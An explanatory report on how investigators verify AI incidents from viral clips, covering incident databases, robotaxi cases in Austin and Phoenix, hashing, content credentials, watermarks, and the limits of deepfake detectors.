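# Verifying and reconstructing AI incidents from viral social media evidence

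## What an AI incident is and what the public gets to see of it

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Examples include a driverless car blocking an ambulance and a legal drafting tool inventing court decisions that a lawyer then files. The first public evidence is often a short video or a screenshot on social media. Statements from the company and public authorities follow, and they may contradict this evidence or one another. Investigators verify the incident by checking whether the material is what it appears to be, and reconstruct it by working out what happened, in what order, and what part the AI system played.

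### Two public collections

The definition above is the working definition of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that groups reports about AI incidents into one record per event. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit, runs it on the model of transport agencies' crash records, so that developers can avoid failures that others have already had. Anyone may submit a report, and human editors decide which event it belongs to. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions and 1,460 recorded incidents in mid-2026. Most submissions were news articles, and the rest included legal filings, academic papers and social media posts. Well over half of the submissions came from the lead editor, Daniel Atherton.

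*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses "implicated" in this definition for an AI system that played an important role in the chain of events, even when other causes contributed. Its practical test is whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. "Near harm" means that something outside the system prevented an injury or loss that could readily have followed. It is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. "Alleged" means that the editors record what public sources claim, without ruling on every fact.

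The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, uses a narrower definition for its collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an event as an AI incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". A robotaxi that narrowly misses a pedestrian would thus be an incident for AIID and a hazard for AIM. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also found that most policy definitions, including the European Union's, require actual harm, while broader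 definitions include events that only threatened it.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) also gathers its material differently, taking clusters of articles about the same event from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models then sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and write the titles and summaries. AIM held about 17,000 entries in September 2026. The OECD does not independently check the articles, and it calls AIM an "automated media discourse monitor".

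Both collections therefore depend mainly on the press, which may have little more than someone's footage on the first day of a story. If a newspaper repeats a false caption, the error can end up in a database.

### Why the clip comes first

Evidence arrived in a fairly typical order in a case from Austin, Texas. In the early hours of 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 near a bar in the city's nightlife district. A bystander filmed a driverless taxi from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, standing in the road among flashing lights, and shared the video on Facebook. The Texas Tribune (2026) quoted an onlooker in the video as saying, "This is why we should not have self-driving cars." *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) reports that the car blocked the road for more than a minute and that an ambulance turned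 round.

Confirmation took about a day. A spokesperson for the ambulance service told Axios that the car "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance" but did not significantly affect patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

Emergency commanders gave a fuller official account only on 29 April, when they answered questions from two city committees, the Austin Chronicle reported. The first emergency call had come at 1:58 am, and the car had stopped in front of the ambulance about eight minutes later. Minutes after that, firefighters found four or five more Waymo cars stacked at another junction, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried and failed to direct the cars with hand signals for several minutes, through several changes of the traffic light. The cars moved after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance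 staff. The obstruction that made the news was therefore the smaller part of the night's trouble. Waymo sent nobody to the meeting and said it had already answered officials' questions and given them a "detailed and confidential overview" of the event.

A bystander can publish within minutes because nobody else has to approve it. The company holds the logs, which record the system's sensor inputs, decisions, commands and software state, but it has legal and commercial reasons to be careful with them. US rules require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, but blocking a street without hitting anything is not a crash. Authorities must collect and compare statements before they publish, and a regulator may wait for several similar cases. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator announced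 only in July 2026 that it had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews.

When an AI system is only software, there may be nothing to film. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) examined agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a browser or a bank account. They argue that to explain why an agent did something harmful, an investigator needs its activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Public databases rarely contain any of these, and the public usually sees a user's screenshot instead.

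Companies do not see every incident either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. A company can first learn of a failure from a public post.

The speed at which evidence spreads also affects which events people hear about. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise an AI failure in it, make a record that survives and get it to a person who will report it. A video of a car with an empty driver's seat in front of an ambulance can pass all of these filters in an hour, while the harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes may never be noticed.

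### Six questions in one

People arguing over a viral clip are often answering different questions, because "what happened?" covers at least six, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Is the item genuine? It may be synthetic media (images, video, audio or text that AI generated or materially altered), a misleading edit, or a real recording of a scene that someone staged. The evidence is the file itself and its provenance, that is, who made it, with what, and how it changed and travelled afterwards.
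2. Where and when was it made? Genuine footage often recirculates under a false place or date. Investigators compare buildings, signs, shadows and weather with maps, satellite images and other records.
3. What physically occurred? This covers positions, distances, speeds and the order of events, which investigators can measure from the frames of a video and check against other cameras.
4. Was an AI system acting? A vehicle may be under the control of its automated driving system, of a person at a distance or of a person at the wheel. Logs are the best evidence, and a company's admission the next best.
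5. Did the system cause the harm? An answer needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and so a timeline of everything else that was going on.
6. What harm resulted? Hospital, dispatch, repair and court records bear on this, as does the testimony of the people affected.

In an invented nineteen-second clip captioned "Robotaxi kills patient", a car with sensors on its roof and nobody in the driver's seat stands across a narrow street at night. An ambulance with its lights on pulls up, waits and reverses out of the picture. An investigator finds the original upload and a second person's video of the same moment from the opposite pavement, which makes fabrication very unlikely. A pharmacy sign and a row of balconies match one street in one city, and a display at a bus stop shows the time. Counting frames shows that the ambulance waited for at least eleven seconds. The investigator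 now knows that the clip is genuine, where and when it was filmed, and what physically happened in view of the camera.

The caption is still unsupported. The empty seat doesn't show whether the driving system stopped the car on its own, a remote worker had told it to wait, or the car had lost power. The car may not have delayed the ambulance at all, since a fire engine may have closed the street further on. If the car did cause a delay, the detour may have taken twenty seconds or five minutes, and the ambulance may have had no patient on board. Studying the same nineteen seconds of video more carefully would not answer these questions.

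Real cases have the same gaps. After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo car by hand because it was blocking emergency crews. DeLatte (2026) reported this from newly released body-camera video in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. A clip of only those seconds, filmed from across the road, would have shown a person driving a robotaxi at a disaster scene, but not that the car had been empty and blocking the crews.

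In Austin it is harder to tell who moved the car. The ambulance service credited a police officer with moving it. According to the summary of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1543* (2026), the officer contacted Waymo through the car's speaker system, and the car then moved into a parking garage. These accounts are compatible, but they don't establish whether the officer, a remote worker or the driving system was controlling the car when it left. The sources also assessed the harm differently. City officials maintained that this blockage did not affect patient care. OECD's machine-written AIM entry, *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026), attributed a brief delay to the car's malfunction and treated the delay itself as disruption of a critical service. Both assessments can be correct, because delaying an ambulance and injuring a patient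 are different harms.

### What each kind of source can show

Bystander footage appears quickly, is shot at close range, usually has sound, and often exists from more than one angle. Its main weakness is that people start filming once something is already wrong, so the seconds that would explain a stop or a swerve tend to be missing. The person filming also chooses where to point the camera and when to stop recording, and social media platforms commonly compress the file and remove its metadata.

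Fixed cameras on shops, doorbells and traffic lights make up for some of this. Many record continuously, so they may capture the approach as well as the aftermath, and because they don't move, it is much easier to take measurements from their footage. But their view is narrow, the picture is often coarse, the clock may be wrong, and many systems overwrite old recordings within days or weeks. The owner also has to be willing to share the footage.

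Of the four sources, only company recordings can provide direct evidence of what the machine detected and commanded. A robotaxi has cameras facing every direction, and its logs can establish whether the automated system was engaged at a given moment. But the company decides whether to release anything, which camera's footage to show and where to cut it, so an authentic extract can leave out the part that matters. Police body-camera video raises a similar problem because it also reaches the public through an institution with an interest in how the incident is portrayed.

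A screenshot is often the only evidence of an incident involving a chatbot or software agent, but it is weak evidence by itself. It shows what was on a display at one moment and may omit the earlier messages, hidden instructions or settings that led to an answer. Anyone can also alter the text of a web page in the browser before capturing it. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to avoid, where possible, screenshots whose origin cannot be traced.

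Investigators learn the most by combining sources, because each source leaves out different things. UC Santa Cruz's *digital detectives* describes how a team of journalists reconstructed the killing of George Floyd by Minneapolis police in 2020. They combined security camera footage, police scanner audio and bystanders' videos with documents and reporting to produce a detailed timeline of Floyd's final minutes.

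### Where the methods come from

That reconstruction is an example of open-source verification, which means testing a claim with publicly available material such as posts, maps, satellite images and public records. The term is unrelated to open-source software. The practice developed in journalism and human rights work, with a good deal of exchange between the two fields. Newsrooms needed it when the first pictures of an event began to come from strangers' phones. Eliot Higgins, a British blogger, began writing in 2012 about the weapons used in the Syrian civil war, relying largely on online videos, and founded the investigative group Bellingcat in 2014. In 2016, Amnesty International brought in a former broadcast news editor to set up its Digital Verification Corps. In an account published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), the editor recalls spending a fellowship three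 years earlier studying what it meant to verify such footage and what ethical questions this raised.

Human rights investigators took up open source investigation partly because they often cannot reach the scene of an alleged crime in time, and the government that controls the scene may be the suspect. In 2009, lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists began meeting at the University of California, Berkeley, to work out common methods. Their work eventually led to the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), published jointly by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the university's Human Rights Center. The protocol divides an investigation into online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis, in that order. Its emphasis on preservation reflects the needs of prosecutors, who must typically be able to show in court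 that a video is authentic and who has handled it.

Most of this also applies to AI incidents, except that a company, rather than a government, holds the records. War crimes lawyers distinguish crime-based evidence, which establishes that an act took place, from linkage evidence, which connects the act to the person responsible. Bystander video is usually much better as crime-based evidence. For a robotaxi, that means video is usually better at showing what the car did than what was controlling it. The operator often has timestamped records on its servers that could show what was in control.

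## Tracing a clip to its first upload and preserving it

By the time a clip goes viral, most people are watching a copy that somebody downloaded, trimmed, captioned and posted again. Each repost can remove footage and information about the video's origin, reduce its sharpness, and add a caption that the person filming never wrote. Investigators therefore work back through the copies to the earliest and fullest one and, if they can, to the phone that recorded it, saving what they find along the way.

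### Saving the post and the file

Saving a clip comes before tracing it because platforms remove footage that breaks their rules, and uploaders delete posts that attract more attention than they wanted. When removal looks likely, OHCHR's Berkeley Protocol advises investigators to immediately save the most reliable version they know of and look for a better one later. Graphic footage is among the most likely to be removed, although it can be very strong evidence.

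Before downloading an item, the investigator quickly checks whether it is relevant to the case, whether it looks reliable at first sight, whether the file is safe to open, and what duties come with keeping it, for instance under data protection law. This avoids collecting material about people who have nothing to do with the event.

For anything that might reach a court, the protocol sets a minimum of three items: the web address, the page's underlying HTML code, and a capture of the full page with the date and time. It recommends a good deal more:

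- the video file itself, in its original format or close to it, with any metadata
- comments and details of the uploader's profile, where they help to explain the clip
- the name of the person who saved it, the internet address of the computer and the time from a synchronised clock
- a hash value, which is a short code computed from the file

A public web archive such as the Wayback Machine can hold another copy that the investigator cannot alter, though these archives often save a page without its video.

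The investigator then stores the file exactly as it arrived, calling it the "evidentiary copy", and does all cropping, slowing and brightening on separate working copies. A log, known as the chain of custody, records who has held the file, when it changed hands and what each person did to it. According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, the International Criminal Court requires this log in chronological order, along with the identities of the source and the original author. Storage media decay, so the protocol repeats the standard advice to keep at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy kept elsewhere, and to check random files for damage.

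A screenshot or PDF is enough for a reporter who only needs a record that they saw a post, and the protocol accepts either for internal work. But it is hard to know on the first day which clip will matter in a lawsuit, and the post may be gone by the time that becomes clear.

### Two kinds of hash

A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length code that a program computes from every bit of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the 64-character hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If an investigator records a video's hash on the day of collection and computes it again two years later, a match shows that the file has not changed since that day. It does not show whether the file was changed earlier. A dishonest investigator could replace both the file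 and the recorded hash, so it helps to send the hash to someone else at the start.

Cryptographic hashes don't work for finding copies because platforms compress uploads, so the Reddit and X versions of one video will have different codes even if they look identical. Perceptual hashing solves this by giving similar pictures similar codes. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of grey cells, calculates their average brightness, and writes 1 for each cell brighter than average and 0 for the rest. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions at which they differ. The example below uses a grid of only nine cells, with brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

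| Picture | Brightness, row by row | Average | Code | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 200 190 60 / 180 90 50 / 70 40 20 | 100 | 110100000 | 0 |
| Compressed, slightly brighter copy | 204 193 66 / 181 107 55 / 73 42 24 | 105 | 110110000 | 1 |
| Unrelated picture | 30 80 210 / 40 60 190 / 50 70 170 | 100 | 001001001 | 6 |

All nine brightness values differ between the original and the copy, but only the middle cell has crossed the average. Practical systems commonly use 64 cells, and for video they compare a series of frames. The user picks a cut-off, perhaps ten differing positions out of 64, and looks at every pair below it.

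Reposters sometimes mirror a video to get past copyright filters. Mirroring the original frame above gives 011001000, at a distance of 4, which is a miss even though the footage is the same. Cropping and large captions cause similar misses. False matches also occur, because dark street scenes with a few bright lamps can look enough alike at this size to match by chance.

### Searching for earlier copies

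Reverse image search finds web pages containing pictures that resemble one the user submits. Most of these services take still images, so the investigator first exports several key frames from the video. The opening frame is a good choice because platforms often use it as the thumbnail, and so is any frame that clearly shows something distinctive. Cropping out captions and black bars helps, as does flipping any frame in which the lettering runs backwards.

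Google, Bing, Yandex and TinEye index different pages, so trying more than one can turn up more matches. An empty result does not mean the clip is new, because search engines index little of what people post in private groups and messaging channels, and may take days to index a public post. Keyword searches can find some of what image searches miss. The Berkeley Protocol recommends using keywords in every relevant language and recording the terms and search engines that led to useful material, though not every result.

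The investigator then records each copy's posting time, length, framing and resolution. Websites may show posting times in the viewer's time zone or only as "2 days ago", but on X, the long number in a post's web address contains the time of posting. Dividing that number by 4,194,304, dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970 in UTC.

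Length and framing help show which copy came from which. A fifteen-second video can't become a forty-second one unless someone adds footage, loops it or slows it down, so the longer version is usually closer to the source, even if it appeared later. A copy that shows more of the scene at the edges is also usually closer to the source. A copy with another account's logo must come from that account's version or a later copy of it. Resolution is a weaker clue because software can enlarge a picture without adding real detail.

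Sometimes the earliest copy is trimmed, and the person who filmed the event posts the full version hours later. Both are worth keeping, because the early copy establishes the latest time the event could have happened and the full version shows more of it.

### Asking the uploader for the original

The first thing to ask an uploader is whether they filmed the clip themselves. The next questions are where and when it was filmed, what happened before the recording began, and whether they have other videos or photographs from the same few minutes. These may show, for example, a vehicle approaching when the viral clip shows it only after it has stopped. They also help confirm that the uploader was there, because someone who copied the clip from another account is unlikely to have them.

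The uploader should send the original through a cloud folder or a cable, because many messaging apps compress video. If the uploader has deleted it, it may still be in the phone's recently deleted folder. OHCHR notes that a deleted file's content stays on a computer's storage until another file overwrites it, so heavy use of the computer reduces the chance of recovery.

The original file is worth finding partly for its metadata, the descriptive information that a device stores with the picture. A phone typically records the date and time, its make and model, the camera settings and, if the owner allows it, GPS coordinates. A video file also contains its frame rate, which matters later for measuring speed. How much of this survives an upload depends on the platform. In an informal test, GoWin Tools' *Do Social Media Platforms Actually Strip Metadata?* (2026) uploaded a photograph from a Google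 Pixel 8 phone, complete with coordinates and a camera serial number, to seven services including Instagram, WhatsApp and Reddit. Removal was usual but not complete, so a downloaded copy is worth inspecting, though it is unlikely to contain much metadata.

Metadata can also mislead. The phone's clock may be wrong, editing software may write a new date, and the "created" date on an investigator's computer is often just the date of the download. Free software lets anyone change most of these fields. A recorded time can support other evidence that it matches, but is a weak basis for a finding by itself.

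### The Phoenix airport collision

In late July 2025, social media users shared a video of two robotaxis that had collided in a car park. The caption said they were Tesla robotaxis in Austin, Texas. In a fact check on 31 July, the news site LatestLY (2025) found that the video was real but showed Waymo cars in Phoenix, Arizona.

Teslarati's *Two driverless Waymo cars collide at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport* (2025) credits the footage to Reddit user HIGH_PRESSURE_TOILET, who posted it in a forum about self-driving cars. It identifies both vehicles as Jaguar I-Paces, which refutes the caption, because Tesla uses its own cars as robotaxis. In the video, the cars have already stopped, with the driver's-side front corner of one still touching the front passenger door of the other. Waymo told Teslarati that the collision happened at low speed with no passengers in either car, and that it was investigating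 the cause.

Details changed as other sites picked up the story. EVWire (2025) credited "r/high_pressure_toilet", but "r/" marks a Reddit forum and "u/" a user, so a reader following the credit would look in the wrong place. A separate LatestLY (2025) article, which included a copy posted on X on 30 July, put the crash between 3 and 4 pm that day. The flyingpenguin blog post *Two Waymo Robotaxis Crash Into Each Other* gave the date as 30 June. Tracing the Reddit upload cannot settle which month is right, because a video posted in July could show a crash from June.

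A better source is a crash report that Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025). It describes a 5-mile-per-hour collision between two Waymo cars in a Phoenix car park at 1:27 pm one day in July. One car had backed out of its space and stopped. The car in the space to its left then began backing out, and the first car moved forward and struck the second car's right side with its front left. Both automated driving systems were engaged, and both cars had to be towed.

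The published report redacts the day and the site's name, so linking it to the video is an inference, but a fairly safe one because the city, the car park setting and the points of contact all match. If the link is right, 30 June was probably a mistake, and the time between 3 and 4 pm may be when somebody saw or posted the aftermath. The report also describes the seconds before the contact, which the video doesn't show. But Waymo wrote that description, and publishing it doesn't mean the regulator has made a finding about fault.

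### How content credentials work

Content credentials are meant to give a file a reliable record of its own history, which would make much of this searching unnecessary. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. It drew on earlier projects by Adobe and by the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and the first consumer camera to use it was a Leica released in October 2023. The process has five steps.

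1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists the device or app, the date and time, and whether AI generated or edited the content.
2. The software computes a cryptographic hash of the picture or video and includes it among the assertions. This ties the statements to one particular file.
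3. It signs the package with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should be able to use. The signed package is the manifest. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which comes in a certificate identifying the signer. As C2PA (2025) explains, recognised authorities stand behind these certificates, as they do for secure websites.
4. When someone edits the file and exports it, the editing program can add a new manifest with a new hash and keep the earlier ones as history. C2PA recommends new manifests only for significant events, such as creation or export, because signing takes time and every extra manifest makes checking harder.
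5. Checking software, known as a validator, recomputes the hash, tests the signatures and looks up whether the certificate comes from an authority on its list.

A change to the protected part of the file makes the fifth step fail. If the check succeeds, the user knows that a particular signer made these statements about this file. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the user decides whether to believe the statements based on the signer's identity.

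### What platforms do with credentials

The absence of credentials does not show whether a clip is real or AI-generated. The system is voluntary, many phones do not sign what they record, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove existing credentials. A bystander's clip of a robotaxi will therefore usually have none. AI-generated video may lack them too. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that the version of OpenAI's Sora video generator for software developers added neither credentials nor a visible watermark.

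The Post uploaded one credentialed Sora video to eight platforms and checked what remained of its credentials. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted how often five platforms labelled AI images and videos, then repeated the test in 2026 with new files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms, except for images on YouTube, and checked for automatic labels a day later.

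| Test | Uploads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on each of 8 platforms | No platform kept the credentials; only YouTube showed a notice, inside the description |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 labelled, or 33 per cent |
| Indicator, 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67 per cent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 |
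| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on 4 platforms | 36 labelled: Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 |

Labelling seems to be improving, but the tests used different tools and platforms, so their percentages do not show a clear trend. Mismatched metadata caused some of the unevenness. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found that Instagram appeared to read one kind of metadata and LinkedIn another, while AI companies differed over which kind they wrote. By September 2026 Instagram was labelling the test files from both Google and OpenAI. However, when Rijsbosch and colleagues judged a sample of ordinary posts by eye, they found a platform's label on only 33 per cent of the deepfakes they identified in politically or socially sensitive contexts.

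An investigator needs the credentials themselves more than the label, and the results for credentials were worse. When the same researchers downloaded their uploads, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own detection tools could still read. Only TikTok consistently added credentials recording its own label. An original file from the uploader that still has its credentials can therefore be far more informative than any copy online.

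### When the credentials are there but wrong

A false picture can carry valid credentials. In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a camera enthusiast, used AI to make an image of a pug flying an aeroplane and got a Nikon Z6 III to sign it as genuine. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he put the image into a file in Nikon's own format and exploited a flaw in the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon suspended its image authenticity service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

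Revoking a certificate helps only if validators check for the revocation. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the Nikon forgery months after Nikon revoked the certificate. Adobe's validator still accepted the signature and another validator rejected it, but neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes this check optional because of concerns about users' privacy.

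In the same tests, Golaszewski and colleagues found weaknesses in how credentials protect the date and place, the details incident investigators most want. They replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed image, and the validators gave no warning. They also gave a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro a false location, which was possible because the phone leaves its GPS coordinates outside the signed part of the file. Credentials can also stop validating over time. An image from an Arizona government trial passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Under C2PA's specification, signatures with trusted timestamps should remain checkable indefinitely.

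Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that journalists and courts should not yet rely on the system, though they consider its cryptography sound and its faults fixable. For now, a credential is best treated as a detailed lead whose date and location need support from evidence outside the file.

Fixing those faults would still leave the scene unverified. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a signature can show that a statement has not changed since signing, but not that the scene was real. A camera can sign a photograph of a screen or of a staged accident. The caption is usually outside the signed file, so someone could have posted the Phoenix video with valid credentials and still called it a Tesla crash in Austin.

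## Detecting generated, edited and staged footage

Most viral clips carry no content credentials, so investigators have to judge the footage by other means. There are four possibilities:

- The clip is wholly generated, and no camera recorded the scene.
- It is genuine but altered. A camera recorded the scene, and someone later cut, retouched or "enhanced" the recording.
- It is genuine but staged. The recording is accurate, but somebody arranged the event for the camera and presented it as spontaneous.
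- It is genuine and spontaneous.

Software can help detect generated and edited clips because generation and editing leave traces in the pixels. It is little use for detecting staged clips, since a camera records a rehearsed fall the same way as a real one. A clip can also belong to more than one category. Many generators can start from a real photograph, for example, and people edit staged clips too.

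Showing that a clip is fake doesn't show that the event never happened. In November 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories examined a video of a woman stumbling off a treadmill and falling out of a gym window. Its *Fact Check* (2026) found that the video was fake but based on a real death in Indonesia in 2024.

### Visible and invisible watermarks

Many video generators stamp a logo or label on their output. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, found a faint AI watermark in the upper-left corner of a clip of a squirrel spinning on top of a Waymo car. The background also had visual glitches, and a detection tool rated the clip as likely AI-generated. Any one of these signs can be misleading, but all three together are good evidence that a clip was generated.

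Visible watermarks are easy to crop or blur, though removing them can leave traces. In a video of paramedics chasing a runaway stretcher, another *Fact Check* from Lead Stories (2026) found blurred patches in two corners and along the left side, where a removal tool had covered the watermarks. The tool had also erased the paramedics' heads whenever they passed through a patch. Watermarks are just as easy to add, so someone who wants to discredit a genuine clip can paste a generator's logo onto it.

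Invisible watermarks are harder to lose by accident. Google's SynthID adds a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels of an image or video, and matching software later looks for that pattern. Google DeepMind (2024) says the video version adapts its image watermark to individual frames.

A simpler scheme than SynthID shows how an invisible mark can survive heavy cropping. Suppose a secret pattern assigns +1 or −1 at random to each of a million pixels, and the generator adds these values to the pixels' brightness, which runs from 0 to 255. Nobody will notice a change of one level. To check a picture, the detector subtracts the average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the difference by the pixel's pattern value and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative results nearly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, the total will usually be within about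 50,000 of zero, or at most a few times that. In a marked picture, it will be about 1,000,000 higher. If someone crops away nine-tenths of the picture, the mark still adds about 100,000, against random variation of about 16,000, as long as the detector can line up the pattern with what remains.

Google's *SynthID Detector* describes a tool that checks text, images, audio and video for the SynthID watermark, which Google adds to the output of its own models. The tool can highlight which parts of a file probably carry the watermark, which helps when someone has used AI to alter one corner of a real photograph. OpenAI also uses SynthID for its images, alongside C2PA metadata. It says the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, while the metadata can hold more information. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that OpenAI's measures cover only its own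 products.

In October 2026, Lead Stories used OpenAI's public checker on a viral video of an officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete road barrier and found a SynthID mark (*Fact Check*, 2026). OpenAI lists images, audio and PDFs as the tool's supported file types, but not video, so the fact-checkers may have submitted a still or the soundtrack.

A watermark match is strong evidence that one of the participating tools made or processed the file. It doesn't show that the scene is invented, because sharpening a genuine frame with one of these tools may also produce a marked file. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence that no AI tool was used, since the clip may come from another company's generator or someone may have removed the mark. Google DeepMind says that it did not design SynthID to stop motivated adversaries.

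### How trained detectors work and fail

A trained detector is a neural network that has learned to give each new clip a suspicion score from many clips labelled "real" or "generated". The user chooses a threshold and treats every clip above it as generated. The detector's sensitivity is the share of generated clips that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of real clips that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, which is the probability that a random generated clip scores higher than a random real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent.

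A trained detector learns whatever separates the real clips from the generated ones in its training data, even if the difference has nothing to do with how generators work. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Skyra, a multimodal language model trained to detect AI video. One version flagged 34 per cent of the clips from a generator called Wan2.2 when their lengths varied, but 96 per cent when they all lasted about five seconds. When the researchers replaced the timestamps in Skyra's input with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, its advantage on clips ending at exactly 5.00 seconds shrank from 49 percentage points to less than two across the generators. Skyra had apparently learned to treat that final timestamp as a sign of generated video, probably because it often accompanied generated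 clips in the training data.

Detectors can also use watermarks as a shortcut for identifying generated clips. *RobustSora* (2025) tested ten detectors on clips from Sora 2, Kling and other generators, and the detectors' accuracy on generated clips fell by 5 to 8 percentage points when the watermarks were removed.

Liang and colleagues' benchmark is unusually close to the footage that incident investigators see. It starts from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other public events. The researchers gave the first frame of each clip, with a text description, to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 clips. Somebody could use the same method to turn a genuine photograph of a robotaxi into a video of a crash. The real and generated clips were all silent and used the same type of compression, so detectors could not use those features to tell them apart.

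| Who or what judged the clips | Generated clips flagged | Real clips accepted as real |
|---|---|---|
| 20 human reviewers | 60% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google chatbot model | about 52–55% | about 72–75% |
| GPT-5.5, an OpenAI chatbot model | 3–4% | over 99% |
| Skyra, best version | 20–79%, depending on the generator | 84% |
| BusterX++, another specially trained language model | 4–9% | 94% |
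| Seven conventional detectors, on average | 4–7% | 95%, by choice of threshold |

The conventional detectors had achieved AUCs of 68 to 99 per cent on earlier benchmarks. Here they averaged 44 to 57 per cent, depending on the generator, which is little better than guessing and sometimes worse. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reported a similar result for VideoSwin, a general video classifier, which averaged 52 per cent across eleven generators.

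Asking a chatbot whether a clip is real is no more dependable. GPT-5.5 answered consistently however the researchers phrased the question, but only because it called almost every clip real. The smallest Qwen3.5 model flagged 20 per cent of generated clips under one wording and 98 per cent under another. Newer chatbots may do better, although larger Qwen models did not consistently beat smaller ones.

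The human reviewers recognised 76 per cent of the clips from the easiest generator as generated, but only 45 per cent of those from Kling and 41 per cent from Seedance 2.0. For 633 generated clips, all five people who saw the clip called it real. Gemini flagged only about a third of these, so human and machine errors overlap.

Clips also become harder to detect as people share them. For 150 of the events, the researchers simulated what can happen to a video on social media. The table shows the average share of generated clips that the specially trained language models still flagged.

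| Treatment of the clip | Generated clips flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| Recompressed | 29.9% |
| Recompressed, with a news badge added | 14.0% |
| Recompressed at half the width and height | 7.9% |
| All of these, and cut to 8 frames per second | 1.4% |

After the full treatment, the versions of Skyra flagged at most 2.4 per cent of the generated clips but wrongly flagged at least 2.7 per cent of the real ones. A flag was therefore, if anything, weak evidence that a clip was real. The result for the news badge is also worrying because hoaxers often add fake broadcast graphics. Investigators should run detectors on the best copy they can find and give little weight to a "real" verdict on a compressed one.

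### What a positive result means

Even a detector much better than these can raise many false alarms. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent, and one in five of the clips it checks is generated. Out of 1,000 clips, it flags 180 of the 200 generated ones and 80 of the 800 real ones. Only 180 of the 260 flagged clips, or 69 per cent, are generated.

The base rate is the share of generated clips among those checked. If the base rate is p and the detector has sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the probability that a flagged clip is generated is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). For the same detector, this probability varies widely with p.

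| Base rate | Flagged clips that are generated | Unflagged clips that are generated |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
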